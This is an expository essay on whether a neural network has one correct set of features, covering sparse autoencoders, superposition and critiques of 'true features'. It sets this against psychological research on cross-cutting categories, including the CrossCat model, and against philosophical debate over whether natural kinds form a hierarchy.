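# Cross-cutting categories and the assumption of one correct feature set in interpretability

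## What would it mean for a network to have one correct set of features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Training produces a huge set of unlabeled numbers, so researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Most look for "features", which are properties of the input that the network represents, and much of the field's work is listing them.

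It is hard to compile one correct list of features even for a familiar object. A violin is a bowed string instrument, so it belongs with the cello rather than the guitar. But a violin made in an eighteenth-century Cremona workshop also belongs with the guitars built there rather than with a factory violin made last year. By appearance, it is a varnished wooden object with a narrow waist, much like a small guitar. These three groupings cut across one another, and all are correct. If a network handles violins competently, which should its features match? Much interpretability research has assumed that the answer is already in the network, as one correct list of features that a good enough tool will find.

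### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes a text, each layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies activations of 512 numbers, one per neuron, in a small model. Each of these activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

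According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction of its own, and the activation is roughly a sum of these directions:

$$a \approx \sum_j v_j\, d_j$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $v_j$ is how strongly the input has that feature. The activation for "violin" might be the sum of a large amount of a "bowed instrument" direction, a little of an "Italian craft" direction, and various amounts of many others.

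Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so we can't simply match each feature to its own neuron. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A positive number then indicates the first feature, a negative number indicates the second, and zero indicates neither. This reading is wrong only when both features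 are present, because they cancel to zero. The scheme works because the features are rare. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one input in ten thousand.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because whether a neuron looks mixed depends partly on the choice of axes. For example, two features might lie at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles.

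### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns the activation $a$ into a much longer list $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the value of one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents are off on any given input. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Each column is the direction of one latent. The full list of columns is the dictionary,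 and the researcher chooses its size in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries, using 8 billion activations.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$ is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so it forces the dictionary to keep information. The sparsity penalty $S(z)$, which in the simplest version is the sum of the latents' values, is small when few latents are active. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activation, so the penalty largely determines which one is used. Some versions add a term that revives latents that never fire, and others drop the penalty and keep only the few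 largest latents. Neither main term depends on what the rest of the network does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues left those downstream effects out of the training objective and used them as a separate check.

A latent is therefore something the tool found, and it may fit a feature well or badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when it is highly active. The latent also isn't active on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead, so "Arabic script" is a good but inexact name for it. The literature often uses "feature" for both the direction inside the network and the property outside it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend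 the philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content.

To train a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then labels a set of inputs by whether they have it and fits a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the property can be read from the activation, though the network may not use it.

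A linear readout's failure is harder to interpret, because a network can store a feature linearly even when no linear readout recovers it well. In the two-features-in-one-number example, the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, while a ReLU reads both almost perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows a quantitative gap between linear storage and linear readout, which earlier work often treated as equivalent.

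### The canonical set

A dictionary is a list of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out what would make such a list the one correct list. It would have to be a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic.

Unique means that no other list would do as well, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the entries. Complete means that the list has everything needed to explain the network. Atomic means that no entry breaks down into simpler ones, so an entry for "Italian violin" is not atomic if the network builds it out of "Italian" and "violin". One list could hold entries from all three ways of sorting a violin, so overlapping categories do not rule out a canonical set on their own. The set would not be unique, however, if two substantively different lists accounted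 for the same activations equally well.

Researchers hoped to find one correct set of features before SAEs existed. They first looked for it in individual neurons, but gave that up because of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues later revived the idea in a more careful form to explain an odd result. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting, and conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of "true features". Many of these features would form tight clusters of nearly identical directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent them all separately, so it would cover each cluster with a single, less specific latent.

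If this picture is right, the choice of dictionary size matters much less than one might fear, because a small dictionary summarizes a larger one. Bricken and colleagues offered it as a conjecture. Elsewhere in the same work, they declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar latents in two separately trained models moved them slightly towards the first view.

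Williams and colleagues quote less guarded phrases from the field's own surveys, such as "ground truth network features" and "carving neural networks at their joints", and call the assumption behind them the One True Decomposition. They argue that this assumption affects how people interpret results. For example, feature splitting looks like a defect if you expect one right answer, but fairly ordinary if you expect several useful levels of description, as in biology. Leask and colleagues found evidence against the idea that any single dictionary size yields a canonical set of features, and they remain unsure whether such a set exists.

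### Three claims that come apart

Talk of "true features" tends to run three claims together:

- **Existence:** the network has a canonical set of features.
- **Recovery:** SAEs find that set.
- **Human match:** the entries in the set are categories that people already use.

Recovery can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a network has six features, three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles to one another. A blue square is then "blue" plus "square", each at strength 1. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs this activation exactly using two latents, with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, also reconstructs it exactly but uses only its "blue square" latent. That latent points along the diagonal between the "blue" and "square" directions and has strength √2,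 so the penalty is about 1.41. The nine-latent SAE therefore has the lower loss, even though its latents are not the network's features.

Human match can also be the only condition that fails. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, which is a definite part of the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could keep such a counter along one direction, and an SAE could find it, but somebody studying the texts that activate the latent would see no pattern. Milder cases occur in practice. One of the three base64 latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds to strings that decode into ordinary text, a real category that few people would have listed in advance.

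Existence is the exception, because no tool can recover a set that doesn't exist. But researchers could still have all the evidence that would make them believe in one. Suppose activations are scattered in a perfectly round cloud on a plane. Any pair of perpendicular axes describes the cloud as well as any other, so no pair is privileged. A tool that starts from the same initial values every time will still return the same pair every time, and researchers will probably find names for the two axes. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude more generally that interpretable latents imply neither that the dictionary is unique nor that the data determine it.

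The claims therefore need different evidence. Shi and colleagues grade statements about a feature on six levels. A successful probe establishes the lowest two, that the information is present and that a given kind of decoder can read it to a stated accuracy. Identifying the feature's direction is a separate, higher level, and a feature's values can be readable even when its direction is not identifiable. Showing that the network uses the feature causally is a higher level still and requires interventions on the network.

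### Smith's objection

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) is an early and unusually explicit statement of doubt. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted the essay on the Alignment Forum in a personal capacity. He distinguishes a weak reading of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong reading, in which all or nearly all of them are. He also identifies a further assumption, called monosemanticity, which is that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If the strong reading and monosemanticity both hold, a long enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network.

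Smith thinks the weak reading is well supported and the rest probably false. One difficulty is that nobody can say what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it is unclear whether the network should have a separate direction for it or a variation on the one for "dog". A bigger dictionary does not help, because in the limit an SAE can give every data point its own latent. Smith compares this to the Borges character Funes, who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that is the opposite of a number system.

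Another difficulty is that a latent's role can depend on the context in which it is examined. In small language models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, but seemed to mean something more specific when judged by the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset.

The deepest objection, which Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a list of explicit features, however long, would leave out knowledge that a system can use without storing it anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it scored better in a long search through possible continuations. The program records its final choice, but it may not store the reason for that choice anywhere.

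Smith expected the objection that nobody holds the strong view, and answered that research plans imply it even when researchers would not defend it. The clearest case is "enumerative safety", the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. This check is reassuring only if the list is complete.

In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that existing methods cannot distinguish a world where the strong reading is false from one where it is true but the features make no sense to humans. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but does not fit the single-direction format would count against the strong reading. He cited a paper on features that are not one-dimensional, which reports that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, a shape that takes two dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that squeezing several correlated one-dimensional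 features into a small space can produce a similar circle, which makes the example less decisive.

Smith also reasoned that if the strong view were true, a wide enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on the ground-truth set, perhaps with a visible jump as its settings change. Smith knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title, and that "SAE realism", the outlook Smith had criticized, had become much less common.

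SAEs can still be useful, as Smith says. How much these problems matter depends on whether the researcher wants what Smith calls existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees. Certifying that a model contains nothing dangerous requires a complete list of its features, but finding one worrying representation, or a way to change one behaviour, requires only the weak claim that some useful features are linear directions. When Bricken and colleagues deleted their Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. That result holds whether or not the other 4,095 entries in the dictionary belong to a canonical set.

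## How do people sort the same things in several ways?

To check whether a network's features match the categories people use, researchers need to know those categories, and people have several sets of them for most things. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*, give the example of steak, which is high in iron because it is a meat and goes with wine because it is a dinner food. "Meat" and "dinner food" are cross-cutting categories, meaning that they share some members but each also has members the other lacks. Bacon is a meat that people usually eat at breakfast, and a plate of pasta can be dinner without meat.

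Psychologists call categories "taxonomic" when they group things by kind, such as meats or fruits, and "script" or "situational" when they group things by occasion, such as breakfast foods. Both sets of categories are taxonomies in the broad sense of a system for categorizing objects.

### Foods by kind and by occasion

The standard work on the subject is Ross and Murphy's *Food for thought* (1999), which reports seven studies of how people think about food. According to Foinant (2024), they chose food because people deal with it in many ways, such as eating it, smelling it, planning meals around it and seeing advertisements for it.

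In one study, people saw the name of a food, such as a bagel, and listed categories it belongs to. About 50% of their answers were taxonomic ("grain") and 42% were situational ("eaten for breakfast"). When people instead sorted foods into groups, taxonomic categories dominated, though situational ones still had some influence.

Ross and Murphy also measured how easily each kind of category comes to mind, using similarity ratings and a speeded priming task, which tests whether seeing a category's name helps people retrieve its members. Script categories, such as "breakfast food", came to mind less easily than taxonomic ones, such as "fruit" or "meat", but more easily than ad hoc categories that people had never used before. If people worked out script categories only when asked, those categories should have been no easier to access than the new ones. The result suggests that people keep script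 categories ready to some degree.

The number of taxonomies a person appears to have depends on how one asks. The listing data show that people do more than classify foods by kind, which someone with only the sorting data might have missed.

Developmental psychologists once thought that young children group things by the events they appear in (script categories) and switch to taxonomic categories as they get older, a view called the "shift theory". Nguyen and Murphy tested this on foods in a 2003 paper, *An apple is more than a fruit*. Nguyen's 2003 doctoral dissertation, *What Kind of Food Is an Apple?*, describes what appear to be the same experiments. A child saw a target food and chose between two others, one unrelated to the target and one that shared a category with it. The shared category was taxonomic, script or evaluative ("healthy foods", "junky foods"), depending on the trial.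 Children aged 4 and 7 picked the related food for all three kinds of category. A modified version of the task found signs of taxonomic and script categories at age 3.

A further experiment tested whether children would put the same food into both systems, since those results could have come from children who knew some foods by kind and others by occasion. The 4- and 7-year-olds did put the same food into both. Foinant credits the 2003 work with showing cross-classification from age 3, which goes slightly further than the dissertation, where the ability is attributed to the two older groups. Later work did find the ability at younger ages. *Cross-Classification and Category Representation in Children's Concepts* (Nguyen, 2007) extended the question beyond food to items such as clothes and things used at school, with children aged 2 to 6. They could place an item in both systems from a young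 age, and one experiment found that they represented it as belonging to both at once.

The shift theory does badly on this evidence. Children seem to have overlapping systems almost as soon as anyone can test them for it.

### The task picks the taxonomy

When people have two systems, the property they are reasoning about often determines which one they use. Heit and Rubinstein (1994) showed this for animals, in experiments that Shafto and colleagues summarise. People learned that one animal had an unfamiliar property and judged whether another animal had it too. They relied on biological groups for anatomical properties, such as having a liver with two chambers that act as one, and on ecological groups for behavioural properties, such as travelling in a zig-zag path. Following this pattern, people should extend a new fact about a bat's liver to a dolphin more readily than to an eagle, and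 a new fact about how a bat moves to an eagle more readily than to a dolphin.

Children also classify the same food in more than one way. *Body and Soul* (Thibaut, Nguyen and Murphy, 2016) describes a task that Nguyen and Murphy used. The child sees ice cream along with milk, another dairy product, and cake, another birthday party food. If the experimenter says that ice cream contains "an ingredient called pary", children tend to choose milk as the other food that contains it. If the experimenter says that people eat ice cream at a novel "special time", they tend to choose cake. Thibaut and colleagues put this ability at age 4. Nguyen is more cautious, reporting it for 7-year-olds and "to a lesser degree" for 4-year-olds.

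The child thus gives two different answers about what ice cream is most like, even though the foods and pictures are the same. Neither answer is more real than the other, because the child was answering two different questions.

The type of property does not always determine which taxonomy people use, though. Thibaut and colleagues tested whether French children would treat the bodily effects of eating a food (a stomachache, say) differently from the psychological effects (feeling happy). Happiness did not follow the occasion, even though foods such as cake and ice cream are eaten together at parties. In a first experiment with 38 children, the experimenter named an effect of a target food, such as strawberry, and asked about three others: watermelon (same kind), whipped cream (same occasion) and barbecue meat (neither). The 9-year-olds extended both types of effect mainly to foods of the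 same kind, while the 4-year-olds showed no such preference. In a second experiment, children had to choose between the same-kind food and the same-occasion food. The preference for the same kind was then weak at age 4 and established by age 5, again for both types of effect. Thibaut and colleagues favour the explanation that children think feelings about food have biological causes. If they are right, people choose a taxonomy based more on what they believe causes the property than on how psychologists label it.

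The format of the question mattered here too. Children who showed little sign of using food kinds when they answered yes-or-no questions began to show it when they had to compare two foods directly. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* distinguishes relations that are "available", meaning a person has them in mind at all, from those that are "salient", meaning they come to mind without prompting. Among 452 New England children aged 6 to 10, taxonomic relations among living things were far more salient than ecological ones, but ecological relations were more salient for children from rural areas than for others. Two people may well have the same taxonomies available and still sort differently because their surroundings have made different ones salient.

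People can also make up new categories to serve a goal. Barsalou (1983) studied groupings such as "things to take out of the house in case of a fire", which might include a passport, a cat and a photo album. These things don't share a material or a usual place in the house. Barsalou's later work found that people use such categories in planning. Training adds other categories. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found that expert physics students group problems by abstract physical principles as well as by how similar they look.

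These goal-based categories are harder to capture in a single list than the categories steak belongs to. A list could include both "meat" and "dinner food". But if people can construct a category whenever a new goal comes up, a complete list of human categories has no obvious end, and most of its entries would be categories a person could construct rather than ones already stored.

### Inferring several taxonomies from one table

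None of this explains how people learn cross-cutting categories, which is hard because finding the groups and finding the properties that define them each depend on the other. Ecological groups of animals are easy to see if you look only at properties like "swims" and "flies". But a learner doesn't know in advance that those properties go together, and the best evidence that they do is that they pick out the same groups of animals.

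Shafto and colleagues proposed a statistical model called CrossCat, which solves both halves of the problem at once. It starts from a table $D$ with a row for each object and a column for each property, where each cell records whether the object has the property. The model divides the columns into groups. *CrossCat* (Mansinghka, Shafto and colleagues, 2015), a later paper that turns the model into a general tool for data analysis, calls these groups "views". Within each view, the model divides the objects into categories using only the properties in that view. Every object therefore belongs to one category in each view, and it can share that category with different objects from one view to the next.

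Write $s$ for the division of properties into $K$ views, $w_k$ for the division of objects into categories within view $k$, and $D_k$ for the columns of the table that fall in that view. The probability of a whole solution, given the table, is

$$P(s, w_1, \dots, w_K \mid D) \;\propto\; P(s)\;\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k)\;\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(D_k \mid w_k)$$

The first two terms are the prior, which favours solutions with few views and few categories. The model builds each division one item at a time. Item number $i$ joins an existing group of $n$ members with probability $n/(i-1+\alpha)$ and starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(i-1+\alpha)$. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so if the first two animals are in the same category, the third joins them with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8, and starts its own with probability 0.2.

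The last term is the likelihood, which favours categories whose members agree. For one property in one category, with $n$ members that have the property and $m$ that lack it, the likelihood is

$$\frac{B(n+\delta,\; m+\delta)}{B(\delta,\; \delta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function and $\delta$, set to 0.25, controls how strongly the model expects agreement. Take two animals and one property. If the animals are in different categories, any pair of values has probability 0.25. If they are in the same category, the probability rises to about 0.42 when both have the property (or both lack it), and drops to about 0.08 when only one does. Sharing a category multiplies the likelihood by 5/3 for each match and by 1/3 for each mismatch.

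Suppose a bat and a dolphin match on three anatomical properties and differ on three habitat properties. With a single set of categories, grouping them multiplies the likelihood by (5/3)³ × (1/3)³, or about 0.17, so the model does better to separate them and ignore what they have in common. With two views, it can group them for anatomy, which multiplies the likelihood by about 4.6, and separate them for habitat, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. Two views are better overall only if this gain outweighs the prior's penalty for the extra view.

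A small data set from the paper illustrates this balance. It describes eight drawn bugs by six properties. The bugs fall into three clean groups by tail, body pattern and head, and into two other groups, with some exceptions, by antennae, feet and legs. The scores below are log probabilities, so those closer to zero are better.

| Solution | Prior on views | Prior on categories | Likelihood | Total |
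|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, with three and two categories | −5.09 | −16.45 | −19.97 | −41.51 |
| One view, with two categories | −1.00 | −6.78 | −34.35 | −42.13 |
| Two views, with three and four categories | −5.09 | −20.03 | −18.55 | −43.68 |

The solution with a single view is simpler but fits much worse. The solution in the bottom row explains every exception, but the improvement in fit is too small to justify two extra categories.

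The two-view solution scores 0.62 higher than the one-view solution, which makes it only about 1.9 times as probable. If we halve $\alpha$ to 0.25 and keep the same data about the bugs, the two-view solution scores −42.74 and the one-view solution −41.81, so the one-view solution wins. The strength of the preference for simplicity therefore partly determines how many taxonomies there are, much as the sparsity penalty partly determines which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. Without any preference for simplicity, CrossCat memorises every cell of the table separately.

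A larger table has far too many possible solutions to score each one. The model searches by proposing small changes, such as moving an object to another category or a property to another view, and it tends to keep the changes that raise the probability. Shafto and colleagues claim that people settle the categories and the relevant properties together, rather than fixing either beforehand, but they do not claim that people search the way the model does.

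### Bats with dolphins, bats with eagles

The paper's main example is a table of 22 animals and 106 properties, filled in by one person. A version of the model that allows only one system of categories finds four groups: mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and invertebrates. These groups account well for properties like "has lungs", but badly for "hunts", "is a carnivore" and "eats leaves", which seem to follow a different pattern.

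CrossCat's best solution has three views. One contains the same four biological groups and accounts for most of the anatomical features. Another sorts the animals roughly by ecology, into flying animals, sea animals, land predators and other land animals, and it accounts for "swims", "flies", "lives in the ocean" and "is dangerous". The bat is grouped with the dolphin and the monkey in the biological view, but with the eagle in the ecological view. The penguin is grouped with the eagle in the biological view and with the dolphin in the ecological view.

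The remaining view holds properties that are rare or noisy in this table, such as "is a rodent" and "is blue". It puts every animal except the frog into a single category, so the model in effect treats these properties as having little use for sorting the animals.

Some properties don't fit the name of the view they ended up in. "Is brown" and "travels in groups" are among the anatomical properties, and "is fast" is among the ecological ones. The table also records one person's beliefs about animals, so the solution describes the structure of those beliefs. It does not establish whether both groupings are also real kinds in nature.

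Musical instruments gave a similar result, with two views. The first divides them into wind, percussion and strings. The second roughly follows the kind of music they are played in. Cello, harp, bassoon and clarinet belong with classical music, and the drum kit and bass guitar with rock. Violins and flutes fall in between, since they appear in both folk and classical music. The first view therefore groups the bass guitar with the cello, while the second groups it with the drum kit.

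Mansinghka and colleagues have since applied CrossCat well outside psychology, to hospital costs, voting records, gene expression and images of handwritten digits, in tables of up to 10 million cells. They also note that when a method allows only one set of categories for a table with many variables, it often finds good categories for one group of variables and treats all the other groups as noise, even when those have a clear structure too.

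### Do people need joint inference?

A model can recover sensible categories without working as people do. Shafto and colleagues therefore compared CrossCat with simpler accounts of how people might arrive at several taxonomies:

- **Single system:** people form one set of categories from all the properties. This is a variant of a standard 1991 model by the psychologist John Anderson.
- **Features-first:** people attend to some of the properties, then form categories from those alone. In one version the subset is random. In another the model searches for properties that resemble one another.
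- **Objects-first:** people form categories from everything, notice which properties these explain poorly, and start again with the leftovers.

In the first set of experiments, 30 people from the MIT community sorted cards showing the eight bugs. After each sort, the experimenter asked if there was another way to sort them that captured new information, until the person ran out of ideas. Of the three sets of cards, one had two systems of three categories each, the second was the three-and-two set scored above, and the third had a single system of two categories. In the second set of experiments, 25 undergraduates at the University of Louisville sorted the names of the animals and the instruments in the same way on a computer.

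The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did. For the bugs, the correlation is between the probability a model assigns to a sort and how often people produced that sort. For the animals and instruments, it is between how often a model puts two items in the same category and how often people do.

| Model | Bugs, three and three | Bugs, three and two | Bugs, one system | Animals | Instruments |
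|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCat | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Single system | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Features-first, random | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Features-first, search | −0.76 | −0.14 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Objects-first | −0.88 | −0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The set with two systems of three categories separates the models most clearly. Its eight bugs fit in a three-by-three grid with one corner missing, where bugs in a row share one set of properties and bugs in a column share another. People had no trouble sorting by row and then by column. The single-system model mixes the two patterns, which cancel out, so it puts all eight bugs in one group. The objects-first model starts from that same group, selects the properties that the grouping explains poorly, and then tends to sort the bugs by a single property.

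The failure of the search version is more instructive because it shows that a reasonable-sounding method, looking for properties that resemble one another, can miss the views. The tail and the head belong to the same view but disagree on five of the eight bugs, as many as the tail and the legs, which belong to different views. Comparing properties two at a time therefore cannot show which ones belong together. This becomes clear only when one set of categories explains several properties at once, which is why the categories and the views are inferred together.

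The case for CrossCat is weaker with the real-world items. It beats the search version by 0.01 on both the animals and the instruments, and the single-system model is also close behind on the instruments. For each of the other models, Shafto and colleagues then examined the 25 pairs of items on which its predictions differed most from CrossCat's. CrossCat was significantly closer to people's answers in every comparison except the one with the objects-first model on the animals, where the two did equally well. The single-system model got pairs such as penguin and seal, or clarinet and harp, wrong. CrossCat also matched the number of categories people used per sort about as well as or better than any other model.

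Each of the bug correlations rests on only a handful of different sorts, so a value like −0.88 is less precise than it looks. The researchers also prompted people to sort in more than one way. In both sets of experiments, they first explained that one can organise foods by type or by meal, and then asked for further ways of sorting until people had none left. That is a fair test of which taxonomies people can find, but it is weak evidence of how many they would use unprompted. The bagel study is better evidence for that. The experiments do establish fairly well that once people look for several taxonomies, they tend to find those that jointly explain the table.

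### Blubber

CrossCat assigns each property to exactly one view, a restriction that people don't seem to share. Shafto and colleagues point out that this is a problem for "has blubber", which depends on both being a mammal and living in water. Sharks live in water and monkeys are mammals, but neither has blubber, so neither view predicts the property alone. The model still has to assign it to one of them.

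The feature "is large" in the animal table has the same problem. According to the paper, size seems related both to biological group, since mammals tend to be big, and to habitat, since flying animals tend not to be. CrossCat grouped it with the noise. A property can look like noise within each taxonomy because it depends on both, and a model that must choose one taxonomy for it cannot record that.

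Similarly, the categories within a view cannot overlap. This suits biological groups, since no animal is both a mammal and a reptile, but it suits situational categories less well. Ross and Murphy found that people tended to rate a food as a good member of one taxonomic category but sometimes as a reasonably good member of several situational ones. CrossCat can represent a food as both a breakfast food and a snack by putting the two categories in separate views, but this splits the situational categories into several systems.

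For blubber, Shafto and colleagues suggest a different prior that allows a property to belong to several views, together with a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a "noisy AND", under which an animal is likely to have blubber only if both its biological category and its ecological category allow for it. They left this for future work and expected it to strengthen the case for joint inference. Views would then be factors that can act together on the same property, rather than separate compartments with their own properties.

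## Does nature have one correct classification?

CrossCat's animal table recorded one person's beliefs, so its two ways of grouping a bat might reflect how people think about bats rather than how bats are. Perhaps nature has only one correct classification, and the others are merely convenient. If so, we might expect a network that had learned the world well to use that classification, and researchers would know roughly what a correct list of features should contain.

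Philosophers discuss this question in terms of natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a standard example. A group containing Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is not a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists six characteristics that philosophers often propose for natural kinds, including that they form a hierarchy.

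### The hierarchic thesis

Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, calls this claim the hierarchic thesis and argues against it. According to the thesis, any two natural kinds $A$ and $B$ satisfy at least one of these conditions:

$$A \cap B = \varnothing, \qquad A \subseteq B, \qquad B \subseteq A$$

The thesis is that any two natural kinds either have no members in common or one contains the other. Mammals and insects have no members in common, and vertebrates include all mammals. Cross-cutting categories share some members, but each also has members that the other lacks. If the thesis is true, natural kinds fit together like the branches of a tree, and when two systems of categories cut across each other, at most one of them consists of natural kinds.

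Richmond Thomason proposed the thesis in 1969, and Peter Gärdenfors later used it to address a puzzle about prediction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but every one has also been "grue", a made-up colour that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things not examined before then. Goodman's puzzle is why we should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. Gärdenfors answered that a natural property has to apply to everything below one of the branching points in the existing scientific tree. "Marsupial" and "vertebrate" pass this test, while "featherless", "biped" and "grue" fail.

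Ian Hacking came to the thesis through Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists with rival theories cannot fully translate each other's terms. *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (McDonough, 2003) traces how Kuhn came to explain this failure of translation by a "no-overlap principle", under which two kind terms can apply to the same thing only if one kind is a subkind of the other. If a new theory's kinds cut across the old ones, the new theory cannot include the old terms. In 1993 Hacking restated the principle as a claim about the structure of scientific kinds, though Khalidi finds it unclear whether Hacking believed it or was only explaining Kuhn.

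### Fleas, flies and tapeworms

In Khalidi's counterexample, fleas and tapeworms are parasites, and fleas and flies are insects, but neither category includes all three. Among many similar cases, "larva" cuts across species, "liquid" cuts across the chemical elements, and "acid" cuts across the division between organic and inorganic compounds. McDonough adds that in the periodic table, the division into metals, semimetals and nonmetals cuts across the families that form its columns. For example, nitrogen and bismuth are in the same column, but nitrogen is a nonmetal and bismuth is a metal.

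A defender could reply that zoology and parasitology are different theories, each with its own hierarchy. Khalidi separates this weaker thesis, that categories don't cross within a single theory, from the stronger one, that they don't cross anywhere in science. He accepts that some self-contained systems are hierarchies, the best known being the Linnaean classification of organisms. But Thomason and Hacking seem to have meant the stronger thesis, since both discuss a division of the world into animal, vegetable and mineral, which belongs to no single theory. The weaker thesis also needs an independent way of telling where one theory stops and another begins. Without one, its defender can assign any two categories that cross to different theories, which makes the defence empty.

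Hacking had already noticed a counterexample himself. Arsenic is a poisonous mineral and hemlock is a poisonous vegetable, so "poison" cuts across "mineral" and "vegetable". He accepted that poison is a scientific category, since toxicology studies it, but denied that it is a "real kind", John Stuart Mill's term for a kind about which there is always more to discover. Hacking thought arsenic was a real kind, but that poisons have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them.

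Khalidi answers that "parasite" passes Mill's test even if "poison" does not. Parasitologists have found, for example, that particular triggers start a parasite's change from its infective to its parasitic stage, and that other triggers start each later change inside the host. Nobody could have worked this out from the definition of a parasite. McDonough questions the test itself, because nobody knows whether the facts about acids or amphibians are inexhaustible, and if chemists someday learned everything about strong electrolytes, it would be odd to stop calling them a scientific kind for that reason.

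Hacking also pointed to Fred Sommers's theory of language, in which the sets of things that predicates can sensibly describe form a hierarchy. But the theory concerns what a predicate can meaningfully apply to, not what it is true of. As McDonough observes, calling a cow a carnivore is false but makes sense. "Carnivore" and "mammal" can therefore fit Sommers's hierarchy and still cut across each other.

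In Khalidi's view, cross-cutting classifications can coexist when they serve different interests. The Linnaean system classifies organisms mainly by descent, while parasitology classifies them by ecological relations among living organisms. Neither classification translates into the other, but accepting one doesn't require rejecting the other. Classical and relativistic mechanics, by contrast, were rivals because they served roughly the same interests. Whatever interest a theory serves, its categories must still support explanations and predictions.

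### Can the hierarchy survive?

Some later work has tried to reconcile cross-cutting kinds with the hierarchic thesis. Havstad (2020), in *Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy*, points to Tobin's (2010) distinction between kinds that cross from one taxonomy to another and those that cross within a single taxonomy. This distinction suggests a compromise in which different sciences may group things differently, but each has one proper hierarchy.

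Havstad's main case counts against that compromise. Nuclear receptors are proteins that bind to DNA and control the production of other proteins. Biologists agree on what they are and recognise 48 of them in humans, yet they group them in three ways:

- by mechanism, such as which kind of molecule activates the receptor
- by ancestry, which they infer by comparing genetic or protein sequences
- by effect on the body, which they infer from the types of cell in which each receptor's gene is active

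These systems group the same receptor with different receptors. The same laboratories use all three, because each helps with a different task, such as finding a molecule that activates a receptor or working out which diseases it might affect. The disagreement is therefore hard to explain by differences between disciplines or by the influence of everyday concerns on science.

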